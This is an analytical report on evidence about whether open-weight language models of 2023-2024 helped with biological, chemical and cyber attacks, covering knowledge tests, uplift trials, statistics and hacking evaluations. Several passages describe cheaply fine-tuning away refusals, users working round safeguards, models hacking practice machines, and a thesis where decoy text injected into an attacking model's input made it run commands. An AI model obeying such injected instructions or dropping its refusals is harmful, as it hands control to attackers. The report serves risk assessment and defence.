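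Finally, a lack of knowledge may not be what stops people. Li and colleagues expect critics to say that the real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. They reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may shrink that obstacle, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that more knowledge adds to the risk even if other obstacles remain. The point about automation and outsourcing concerns the future and does little to show that the models of 2024 were dangerous. The point about getting around the obstacle is stronger, but it applies only to particular facts, while a WMDP score is an average over all the test's questions. In a 2026 laboratory trial, novices with AI models did no better overall than novices with only the internet, which is some direct evidence against a simple link between knowledge and practical success.

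### Saturation

WMDP has also lost much of its power to distinguish between models. On the biology questions, GPT-4 scored 82.2% in 2023 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 84% in 2024. The best open models in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, both released in 2025, scored just over 86%, about four points above GPT-4. Over the same two years, GPQA Diamond scores more than doubled, from 33% for GPT-4 to 69.7% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

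Scores on the chemistry questions leave more room for improvement. GPT-4 scored 64.7% and Qwen2.5 72B scored 64%, while GLM-5.3, a 2026 open-weight model from China, scored 78.2% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam, the model introduced in that report, scored 62.4%, lower than GPT-4 had three years earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that higher accuracy doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

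A model just short of a dangerous level and one well past it can get similar scores on a saturated test. In biology, Qwen2.5 72B scored within three points of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released nearly a year later. That small gap doesn't show that open-weight models were as dangerous in 2024 as in 2025.

### What low scores show

Low scores on the right tests can be more informative than high ones, which is why Meta begins with a test that can rule a model out as dangerous. Li and colleagues make the same argument for WMDP. The invented figures below illustrate this with an easy test of knowledge and a hard test of practical skill.

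| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Effect of a pass on the odds of danger | Effect of a fail on the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | Multiplies them by 1.6 | Divides them by 8 |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | Multiplies them by 14 | Divides them by 3 |

Passing the easy test is very weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because most harmless models pass it too. Failing the hard test is stronger evidence that a model is safe, and failing the easy test is stronger still.

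Failing a hard test is evidence that a model isn't dangerous only if dangerous models usually pass it. If the pass mark is too high, a dangerous model could fail. A model that scored 20% on the Virology Capabilities Test would almost match the average expert, while experts' consensus answers scored 80% on a different multiple-choice test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. A model's score therefore has to be compared with the scores of people with the relevant skill on the same questions.

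By this reasoning, the near-chance scores of Llama 2 70B and Mixtral on GPQA are fairly good evidence that both models were safe, and they outweigh Mixtral's 74.8% on the WMDP biology questions.

The evidence against dangerous capability is weaker for Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, which all scored above 50% on GPQA, so the easier tests no longer rule it out. The best remaining evidence is indirect. If the models that OpenAI tested in 2025 still scored below the median scientist on the short-answer ProtocolQA questions, the open models of 2024 probably would have too. This makes it less likely that they could have solved a novice's laboratory problems, but they may still have been able to help with planning or simpler steps.

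Li and colleagues suggest that models scoring above some threshold on WMDP go on to fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. Qwen2.5 72B, which scored slightly higher than GPT-4 in biology, would have been an obvious candidate.

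## Trials of Llama 2 and Llama 3 in planning biological and chemical attacks

A knowledge test measures what a model can answer, but an attacker would also have to ask the right questions and use the replies. Planning exercises come closer to that situation: volunteers play attackers and write plans with the model's help, and specialists judge the plans. Two published exercises used open-weight models from before 2025, a hackathon with Llama 2 in 2023 and a controlled trial of Llama 3 in 2024. Neither included a model from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

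### The Llama 2 hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The seventeen participants ranged from people with no expertise to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a bioterrorist who was open about his aims and wanted to learn how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so a new release would probably not cause another pandemic.

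Participants typed their requests into two versions of Llama 2 70B in parallel. Despite its name, the "Base" version was Meta's post-trained chat model, with its refusals intact. Outside developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the "Spicy" version to answer anything. The researchers spent about $20 training the Spicy version further on published virology papers, and reported that this made it no more accurate or capable. Participants could also search the web for papers the models suggested.

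The refusing version rejected nearly every openly malicious request, while the uncensored one nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had gathered all the information for any of the routes the researchers had mapped in advance, though one came very close. Participants wasted a lot of time on facts and citations the models had invented. All but one still found the uncensored version much more helpful than the refusing one.

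The researchers then asked the uncensored model about the pieces that participants had missed, and it could supply each of them when asked the right question. They also found that it could take a user through the easiest route in about 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its errors. But a person who can spot a false statement about virology already has much of the knowledge the model is supposed to provide. The 30-minute run therefore shows what information the model contained, while the participants' results are a better guide to what a novice could have learned from it.

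The hackathon could not measure uplift because every participant had a model. Comparing the two versions shows only the effect of refusals. Suppose, hypothetically, that people find two of ten necessary facts with a refusing model, seven with a search engine and eight with an uncensored model. They find four times as many facts with the uncensored model as with the refusing one, but only one more than with the search engine.

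### The dispute over the missing control group

One of the main complaints in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a review of the evidence on open models and bioterrorism by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, was the lack of a group with only a search engine. 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict open models because of bioweapons has to show that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. The hackathon addressed neither point. The researchers had drawn up their list of necessary information from public sources, so experts could evidently find it without Llama 2. Nobody checked how much of it the 17 participants would have found in the same time with a search engine.

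Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that current and especially future models make complex subjects easier to understand, which helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that they did not claim models provide otherwise unattainable information. 1a3orn replied that someone could have made exactly the same case against search engines when they first appeared. If the claim was about future models, an experiment with Llama 2 did little to support it. The review also objected that the researchers added a statement to their paper after early criticism, saying that the extra virology training made no difference, but showed no test of this.

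A co-author of the paper accepted much of the criticism in the comments. The team had discussed including a search-engine group but decided against it. The co-author agreed that the paper does not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about later models. The co-author argued that a model is valuable as a cheap expert that can explain a protocol or help design an experiment, and that the ability to do this for cancer research would carry over to dangerous viruses. The co-author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years.

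1a3orn was not persuaded, partly because many of the laboratory questions a bioterrorist would ask sound harmless. A closed model with good refusals would answer them too, so banning open models would do little to hinder an attacker.

The two sides disagreed less about Llama 2 than the tone of their exchange suggests. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which uncontrolled release does more harm than good. Their forecast about stronger models was reasonable but rested on the general pace of AI progress. The hackathon supported only one part of the forecast, that anyone can cheaply remove refusals from a model with public weights.

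### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Unlike the hackathon, Meta's own trial had a comparison group. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictional biological or chemical attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations. Control teams used only the internet, and the others also had Llama 3 70B or 405B, which could search the web, run code and retrieve passages from hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance.

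Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. Meta then used a Delphi process, in which experts compare and reconsider their judgements, and pooled the results into one overall score. The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those without it. The same was true when Meta looked separately at each model, and at chemical and biological scenarios. After checking the results with outside specialists in these weapons, Meta judged that there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase the threat of such attacks.

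The design had real strengths. A model with search, documents and code is much closer to what a determined user would build than a plain chat window. Teams can also divide the work, as some real attackers have done. But Meta left out most of what a reader would need in order to judge the result:

- how many teams took part
- how much better or worse the teams with Llama 3 did, and the margin of error
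- how large an effect the trial could have detected
- whether the model still refused dangerous requests
- whether low-skill and moderate-skill teams had different results
- whether the graders knew which teams had used the model

Meta says that a preliminary study included a "robust power analysis" to make sure the sample was large enough. A power analysis calculates how many participants a trial needs to detect an effect of a chosen size, so it is reassuring only if the chosen size was small enough for the trial to detect any effect that matters. Meta doesn't give that size. The omission is odd, because the same paper reports that a separate trial of Llama 3 as an aid to hacking had 62 volunteers.

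If the teams used the version of Llama 3 that Meta released, they may have spent part of their six hours trying to get past its refusals, as people did in other trials. An attacker could remove the refusals, so such a trial would understate what the release made possible. Meta's account does not rule out that this happened.

### Two trials with published numbers

Two trials from early 2024 give an idea of the numbers missing from Meta's account. They are also better evidence than most company testing at the time. Gupta and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly relied on expert testers' qualitative judgements, without control groups or preset statistical thresholds.

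*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, tested two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. A week later, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial of GPT-4.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three, plus three extra teams | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students |
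| Groups | Four of the 12 teams with the internet only, eight with a model as well | 25 experts and 25 students with the internet only, the same numbers with GPT-4 as well |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | A session of up to five hours |
| Refusals | On | Off for experts, on for students |
| Task | A full plan for a biological attack | Five separate questions, one for each stage |
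| Scale | 1 to 9 | 1 to 10 |
| Change with a model | −0.22 points | Accuracy: +0.88 points for experts, +0.25 for students |
| Significance | Not significant (p = 0.64) | Not significant after correction for multiple comparisons |

In the RAND trial, plans from the four internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and plans from the eight model-assisted teams averaged 3.30. No team reached 7, the minimum for a satisfactory plan on RAND's scale. Each score was the geometric mean of biological and operational feasibility, so a weak score on either sharply lowers the overall score. One model-assisted team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, for an overall score of 2.37.

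One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searches. The other answered more readily, but its users spent time checking its answers, and its teams scored an average of 0.56 points below the internet-only teams. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The scores of the three extra teams depended heavily on their members. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15, despite having access to a model. A team of people very experienced with language models, but with no background in biology or operations, scored highest, with 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credit its biology score mainly to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature. Its overall score is also inflated, because fewer experts graded its plan and the plan did not go through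 the discussion stage, which lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

This is some evidence that the models of 2023 could not make up for a lack of biological training. The evidence would be stronger if RAND had also tested similar teams without a model, since those teams might have done even worse.

OpenAI found small gains from GPT-4, with completeness scores rising by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts without it. Participants with the model did not work faster or find the tasks easier. Graders did not know who had used GPT-4, but GPT-4 users wrote longer answers, which may have raised their completeness scores.

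Experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts one that didn't refuse requests, while the students had the ordinary one and spent noticeable time trying to get round its safeguards. Experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, because their model didn't refuse, or by chance. The students' small gain is also a poor guide to how much novices could have gained from an open-weight model without refusals.

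### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A small trial can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

People with the same resources get different scores, and the standard deviation measures how much those scores typically vary. With *n* people in each of two groups, chance alone makes the difference between the group averages vary by about √(2 ÷ *n*) standard deviations, an amount called the standard error.

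To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the real effect were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall short half the time. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.8:

smallest effect detected 80% of the time ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With 25 people in each group, as in OpenAI's trial, the square root is 0.28 and the result is about 0.8 standard deviations. The last column below converts such effects into a more familiar measure, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that 10% of people reach some high mark without a model.

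| People in each group | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time (standard deviations) | Share reaching the mark with a model that has this effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 51% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 19% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 14% |

A trial with 25 people in each group can therefore reliably detect a model that triples the share of people who reach the mark. If the model only doubled that share, to about 22%, the effect would be half a standard deviation, and the trial would miss it about 60% of the time. Comparing success rates takes more people than comparing average scores. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% with 80% power would take about 140 people in each group.

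OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It also used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This guards against false positives, which are likely when researchers test many outcomes, but it makes real effects harder to detect. With ten comparisons, for example, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and with 25 people in each group the smallest reliably detectable effect would grow from 0.8 standard deviations to about one.

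OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. It probably means the difference for experts, who gained much more than students. OpenAI used one-sided tests for improvement, and with 25 people in each group, a measured gain of just under half a standard deviation is significant on such a test. If so, the experts' gain was at least that large, which is far from negligible.

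The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised OpenAI for relying on the correction. He also pointed out that the participants worked alone and had little time, whereas a real group could cooperate and learn by trial and error. In his view, even a tiny effect on bioweapons could be disastrous.

His objection to the correction is partly right. Picking total accuracy after seeing the data would be cherry-picking, so the experts' result can't count as proof of uplift. But the correction protects against false alarms, and in a safety test a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made the same point. GPT-4 without refusals probably helped trained biologists write somewhat better answers, but the trial could not determine by how much. A summary of the trial on the forum LessWrong was nevertheless headlined *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of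 bioterrorism attacks*, although its text noted that the sample was too small to detect small effects.

The RAND trial had even less statistical power because it compared teams, with four on one side and eight on the other. It could reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.9 standard deviations, or about 1.7 points on the nine-point scale. The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, still well short of satisfactory. RAND's data therefore rule out a benefit large enough to make typical teams competent planners, at least with the refusals in place.

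Nobody outside Meta can do the same calculation for Llama 3, because Meta has not published the number of participants. If Meta had recruited 62 people, as it did for its hacking trial, it would have had 31 teams of two, or about 15 teams in each group. It could then have reliably detected only effects of about one standard deviation or more. The separate analyses of biological and chemical scenarios would each have had about half as many teams, and could have missed effects of almost 1.5 standard deviations. Meta may have recruited far more people, but its finding of no significant uplift is hard to interpret without the number.

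Trials have stayed small partly because they are expensive and because each participant learns something about making biological threats. OpenAI said it had deliberately limited the number of people exposed in this way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days and a version of Claude without its safeguards. It lists no trial for Meta, which suggests that it didn't count Meta's 2024 trial.

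Some developers have also continued to treat small trials as proof of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with 20 novices, half using Beam and half using another model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group, so like the Llama 2 hackathon it couldn't measure uplift beyond what the internet provides. The task was also too hard to reveal partial help, since nearly everyone scored zero.

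### What the trials rule out

The low quality of the plans is better evidence that the models weren't dangerous than the lack of a significant difference between groups. Judging quality doesn't depend on a comparison, so a missing control group matters less. None of the 17 people at the Llama 2 hackathon found a complete route, and none of the 11 RAND teams with a model wrote a satisfactory plan. If the models of 2023 had made planning easy, at least a few of these people should have succeeded.

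These trials were too small to rule out occasional success. If one in six people could have completed the hackathon's task, a group of 17 would still have had no successes about 5% of the time. The same would be true of RAND's 11 teams if nearly one in four could have succeeded. Real attackers might also be more persistent than volunteers, who had only a few hours at the hackathon.

Meta's trial of Llama 3 is reasonable evidence against a very large average gain for pairs with little or moderate training who spend a day on a written plan. Such a gain would probably have shown up even in a small trial, unless refusals suppressed it. The trial can't rule out a moderate gain. It also can't show whether the model greatly helped a few teams, because Meta reported only comparisons of overall performance. A model could greatly improve a few plans while leaving the average almost unchanged, and an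 attack needs only one capable group.

Members of Meta's teams had at most some formal training and practical experience, so its trials don't show whether Llama would help experts. OpenAI ran the only planning trial of the period that gave trained biologists a model without refusals, and the biologists appeared to benefit. Llama 3.1 405B outscored the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI used on GPQA, so an uncensored copy might well have given experts similar help with written questions, but nobody has published a test of this.

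All these trials assessed written work, not laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small trial of practical work with ChatGPT, and RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues from conversations with Llama 3.1 405B that it could already give accurate guidance. Time limits may also have hidden some benefits, since six hours may have been too short for Meta's teams to learn to use Llama 3 well. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a 2026 study with newer models, novices had up to 13 hours for the longest computer-based tasks and did substantially better with a model than with the internet alone. However, RAND's teams had up to 80 hours each and still showed no measurable benefit from 2023 models.

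Meta's result probably also applies to weaker open models such as Mixtral and Qwen2. It is much less informative about DeepSeek-V3, which no one is known to have tested in a planning trial.

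## Tests of open models as hacking tools

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, because they can safely let it attack a practice computer and see whether it breaks in.

A model could help a criminal by advising them on attacks, by breaking into systems on its own, or by making simple fraud cheaper to run on a large scale. In phishing, for example, criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, since writing a persuasive email doesn't require any knowledge of network security.

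Meta tested Llama 3.1 405B for all three and published the results in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) on 23 July 2024, the day it released the model. The paper also covers risks to companies that build Llama into their own products.

### Advising a human attacker

Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered for the first test. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each had one hour to break into a practice system on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, using search engines but no language model. They then had an hour on a different system of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3.1 405B as a chat assistant. The researchers recorded how many of four attack phases each person completed: surveying the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining greater control of the machine.

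| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase with the model | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
| Statistically significant | No | No |

No novice completed every phase of either challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. One participant joked that the AI "is as bad as I am" at these challenges. Another said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits, the techniques or code that take advantage of a weakness.

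The order of the two hours makes the 22% hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so by the second hour they had already had an hour's practice. The measured change therefore combines three things:

measured change = effect of the model + effect of practice + difference in difficulty between the challenges

A better design would have had half the volunteers start with the model. Practice would then increase the apparent benefit for people who used the model second and reduce it by about the same amount for people who used it first, so averaging the two groups would cancel the effect of practice. Swapping the two challenges in the same way would cancel any difference in their difficulty.

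Wan and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the results. They also say a benefit could have been hidden because scheduled meetings may have cut into some participants' second hour, and because some participants may have hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, wanting complete records for the observers. Practice was probably the largest of these effects for novices, because an hour of hacking teaches a beginner more than an expert. If so, the model's true benefit to novices was smaller than 22%, although the data are not enough to confirm this.

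The trial was also small, although testing each person twice made it more sensitive than comparing separate groups of the same size. With 31 people in a group, such a trial can reliably detect an average change of about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it could have detected only large effects. The 22% is a relative increase, so if novices averaged one phase without the model, it would amount to one extra phase for every four or five people.

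The trial is fair evidence that an hour with Llama 3.1 didn't make technically trained people competent hackers, but weaker evidence about attackers who could practise with the model for weeks.

### Acting alone

In its second test, Meta gave the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 control of a computer with standard hacking tools and told them to attack a Windows server with known weaknesses. Each model worked without a human attacker, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The test followed the main phases of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

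Across 85 runs, the models efficiently found the services running on the network. They sometimes identified a weakness but struggled to choose and apply the right technique. Every attempt to exploit a weakness failed, and no model managed to keep access to the server or damage it. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low.

As in the planning trials, a lack of successes doesn't rule out a low success rate, which here could have been as high as about 3.5%. That rate would be little use against one target, but a criminal who attacked thousands of similar computers could still profit from it.

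A more important weakness is that Meta used very simple scaffolding. It did not prompt the models to reason step by step or fine-tune them for hacking, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined user might have got further. Llama 3.1 405B did lead in one area, beating GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI, by 22% on a set of small programs with deliberate flaws. However, the researchers found no evidence that any language model outperformed ordinary security tools on software of realistic size.

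### Published weaknesses in real software

Independent researchers had already found a large gap between open and closed models. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 already disclosed weaknesses in real software for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Organisations often install fixes late, which gives attackers time to exploit such weaknesses. The researchers reproduced the weaknesses in an isolated environment and built an agent in 91 lines of code that could use a web browser, a search engine and a command line.

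The agent received each weakness's published description and had five attempts at it. It succeeded on 13 of the 15 with GPT-4, and on none with GPT-3.5 or any of eight open models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. An earlier study from the same group, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), had a similar result on specially built websites. GPT-4 hacked 73% of them, GPT-3.5 7% and the open models none.

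GPT-4 depended heavily on the descriptions. Without them, it identified the right weakness in five of 15 cases but exploited only one. Finding an unknown weakness was therefore much harder for it than exploiting a known one.

Wan and colleagues report an objection from a critic, Rohlf, who argued that GPT-4 may have only applied exploits that others had already published. Fang and colleagues point out that 11 of the weaknesses became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that it exploited nine of those. But the agent could search the web, so it may still have found published exploits. Fang and colleagues also withheld their prompt for ethical reasons, which makes the result harder for others to check. If the task only required finding and running someone else's exploit, the open models Llama 2 and Mixtral failed even at that.

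The open models of early 2024 probably did poorly because they were bad at using tools, which Fang and colleagues noticed in their own tests. If so, the models' poor results were weak evidence of what they knew, and better tool use could quickly make the next generation more capable. Tests of the July 2024 models are therefore more important than tests of Llama 2.

### Harder challenges

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams find and exploit a flaw in a program or website to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. The fastest human team's time on each task, a measure of its difficulty, ranged from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours.

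Each model had one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. In a second set of runs, the researchers broke each task into a series of questions that led towards the flag. The table shows numbers of tasks, converted from the researchers' percentages.

| Model | Access | Flags found alone (of 40) | Flags found with guidance (of 40) | Human time for hardest task solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 7 | 6 | 11 min |
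| GPT-4o | Closed | 5 | 7 | 11 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 | 5 | 11 min |
| o1-preview | Closed | 4 | 4 | 11 min |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3 | 6 | 9 min |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 3 | 2 | 9 min |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 3 | 2 | 9 min |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 2 | 3 | 9 min |

Llama 3.1 405B solved 7.5% of the tasks without guidance. The best closed model solved only four more, and no unguided model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, Llama 3.1 found as many flags as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result may overstate Llama's ability, because Claude answered 44% of the intermediate questions correctly and Llama only 21%.

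These scores probably understate what all the models could do. Zhang and colleagues gave the two strongest closed models three attempts and several kinds of scaffolding, but did not do the same for Llama. GPT-4o solved seven tasks instead of five when given three attempts, and Claude solved eight when it had a more flexible command line or could search the web. With similar gains, Llama would have solved perhaps four or five tasks, all of them easy by the standards of professional competitors.

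Refusals had little effect on these results. The researchers told the models that they were taking part in a security exercise, and only the Claude models ever refused on ethical grounds.

### Where open models matched closed ones

The strongest evidence that open models had caught up comes from *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge. Heckel thought that Meta's scaffolding had held Llama back, because it made the model type each command in full and gave it no way to respond when a program asked for further input, as many hacking tools do. Heckel's agent could keep a session open, wait for slow programs to finish and use a standard toolkit of ready-made exploits.

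Each model made three attempts to hack each of nine retired practice machines that Hack The Box rated as easy. The table totals the results, and its last column counts the runs in which the model retrieved a file proving it had full control of the machine.

| Model | Access | Runs that broke in (of 27) | Runs with full control (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 17 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 15 | 8 |
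| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 8 | 3 |

Heckel concluded that downloadable models had caught up with closed ones. The results support this for Mistral Large 2, which broke in almost as often as GPT-4o, but not for Llama 3.1 405B, which broke in less than half as often as GPT-4o and did no better on any machine. This matters for judging the period because the better hacking model of the two came from a company with no known weapons or cyber assessment.

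Heckel also tested three smaller models, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and two versions of Llama 3 8B, on three of the easiest machines. None carried out a meaningful attack. One had been modified to stop refusing requests and another had received extra training on cybersecurity, which suggests that neither change could make up for poor general ability.

The tasks were also narrow. All nine machines had known weaknesses, and the models succeeded in only one of 27 attempts on the three that required more than running a ready-made exploit. Solutions to the retired machines are public, so the models may have remembered some of them. Heckel warns against treating the results in isolation as proof of a significant cyber threat.

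Criminals didn't need a language model to attack known weaknesses automatically. Heckel describes Conficker, a self-spreading program that appeared around 2008, exploited a Windows flaw that already had a fix, and built a huge network of infected computers. An agent that breaks into easy machines one at a time adds little to this. Its advantage would be the ability to adapt to computers its developer had not anticipated, but the results on the three harder machines suggest that the 2024 models had little of this ability.

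AI agents also gave defenders a new weakness to exploit. Heckel set up decoy machines that displayed text designed to mislead an attacking model. When the text told the model to run a command, GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral all did so in every run. After a warning, GPT-4o stopped running the command, but Llama and Mistral still ran it every time.

### Phishing and other fraud

Open models of 2024 look most useful to criminals for phishing. Wan and colleagues had each model chat with another language model playing the victim and try to persuade it to install malware or reveal confidential information. A language model also judged the conversations, 250 for each model. Four people graded ten conversations per model from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model was which.

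| Model | Access | Average human grade | Rank from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 2.90 | 1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | Open | No figure stated | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | No figure stated | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 2.62 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 1.53 | 5 |

The AI judge, whose scores generally agreed with those of the human graders, placed Qwen 2 72B close behind GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B did worse at fraud than the smaller 70B version. Meta used versions of Llama that did not refuse requests.

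The main limitation is that the victim was a language model, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding and colleagues (2026) instead emailed 101 people. Their automated tool gathered public information about each person and wrote a personalised message from it.

| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
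|---|---|
| Control group | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a human reviewing its work | 56% |

If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, and the margin of error on the 54% figures is about 20 percentage points either way. The study therefore can't show that the AI was exactly as good as human experts, but it does show that automated personalized emails can work much better than the control emails. The figures are for the whole tool, so they don't measure how well a particular open model would have done.

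A model only needs to be as persuasive as a person to be useful to a criminal, because it works all day and costs very little. An open model also lets the criminal avoid a developer's monitoring. A market for such help already existed in 2024. Heckel describes hundreds of illicit AI services that assisted with malware and deception.

Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than other publicly available models. They are probably right about marginal risk, but anyone could already download Qwen 2 72B, one of the models they compared it with, so the comparison gives little indication of the total risk from open models.

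### Why cyber has no single threshold

For biology and chemistry, developers worry mainly about a rare attack that kills many people, so a single threshold makes some sense. Cyberattacks, however, range from a stolen password to the failure of a power grid, and a model can increase the harm from small attacks without coming close to being able to cause a large one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals send a million phishing messages a year, one in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1,000. The total loss is $1 million. If a model lets them send twice as many messages of the same quality, the loss doubles but the success rate stays the same, so an uplift trial that compares success rates would miss the increase.

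If ten groups a year try to cause a $10 billion failure of a national system, and a model raises each group's chance of success from zero to one in a thousand, the expected loss rises by $100 million a year. A tiny increase in the ability to cause a catastrophe can therefore matter more than a doubling of petty fraud, but it is much harder to measure because most years would pass without a successful attack.

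Developers' thresholds mostly concern serious attacks. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) defines Amazon's critical threshold as the ability to help a non-expert find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research allow. Meta has two scenarios of concern, Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* later assessed another of its models against them. The threshold in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) has several elements, including the ability to create new or sophisticated attacks that a skilled human would recognise as effective, and a shift in the methods attackers use.

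The open models of 2024 fell well short of these standards. The novices in Meta's trial couldn't complete an attack with Llama 3.1's help, and open models working alone succeeded only against weak targets with known flaws. But the same models probably did make fraud cheaper, a harm that thresholds about vulnerabilities would not detect.

Like knowledge tests, capture-the-flag challenges are better at ruling out serious danger than at establishing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes strong performance on such challenges as "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. The challenges have a clear goal and a planted flag, while a real attacker has to decide what to look for and avoid defenders. If success on the challenges is necessary, the models' failures in 2024 are fairly good evidence that they couldn't carry out harder attacks, at least with the scaffolding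 researchers gave them.

### The state of cyber evaluations in 2026

By 2026, evaluators had largely moved from isolated puzzles to whole simulated networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, contains 15 real web applications and eight company-style networks with 156 internal computers. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

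These tests begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network. In Meta's 2024 test, Llama 3.1 never got that far.

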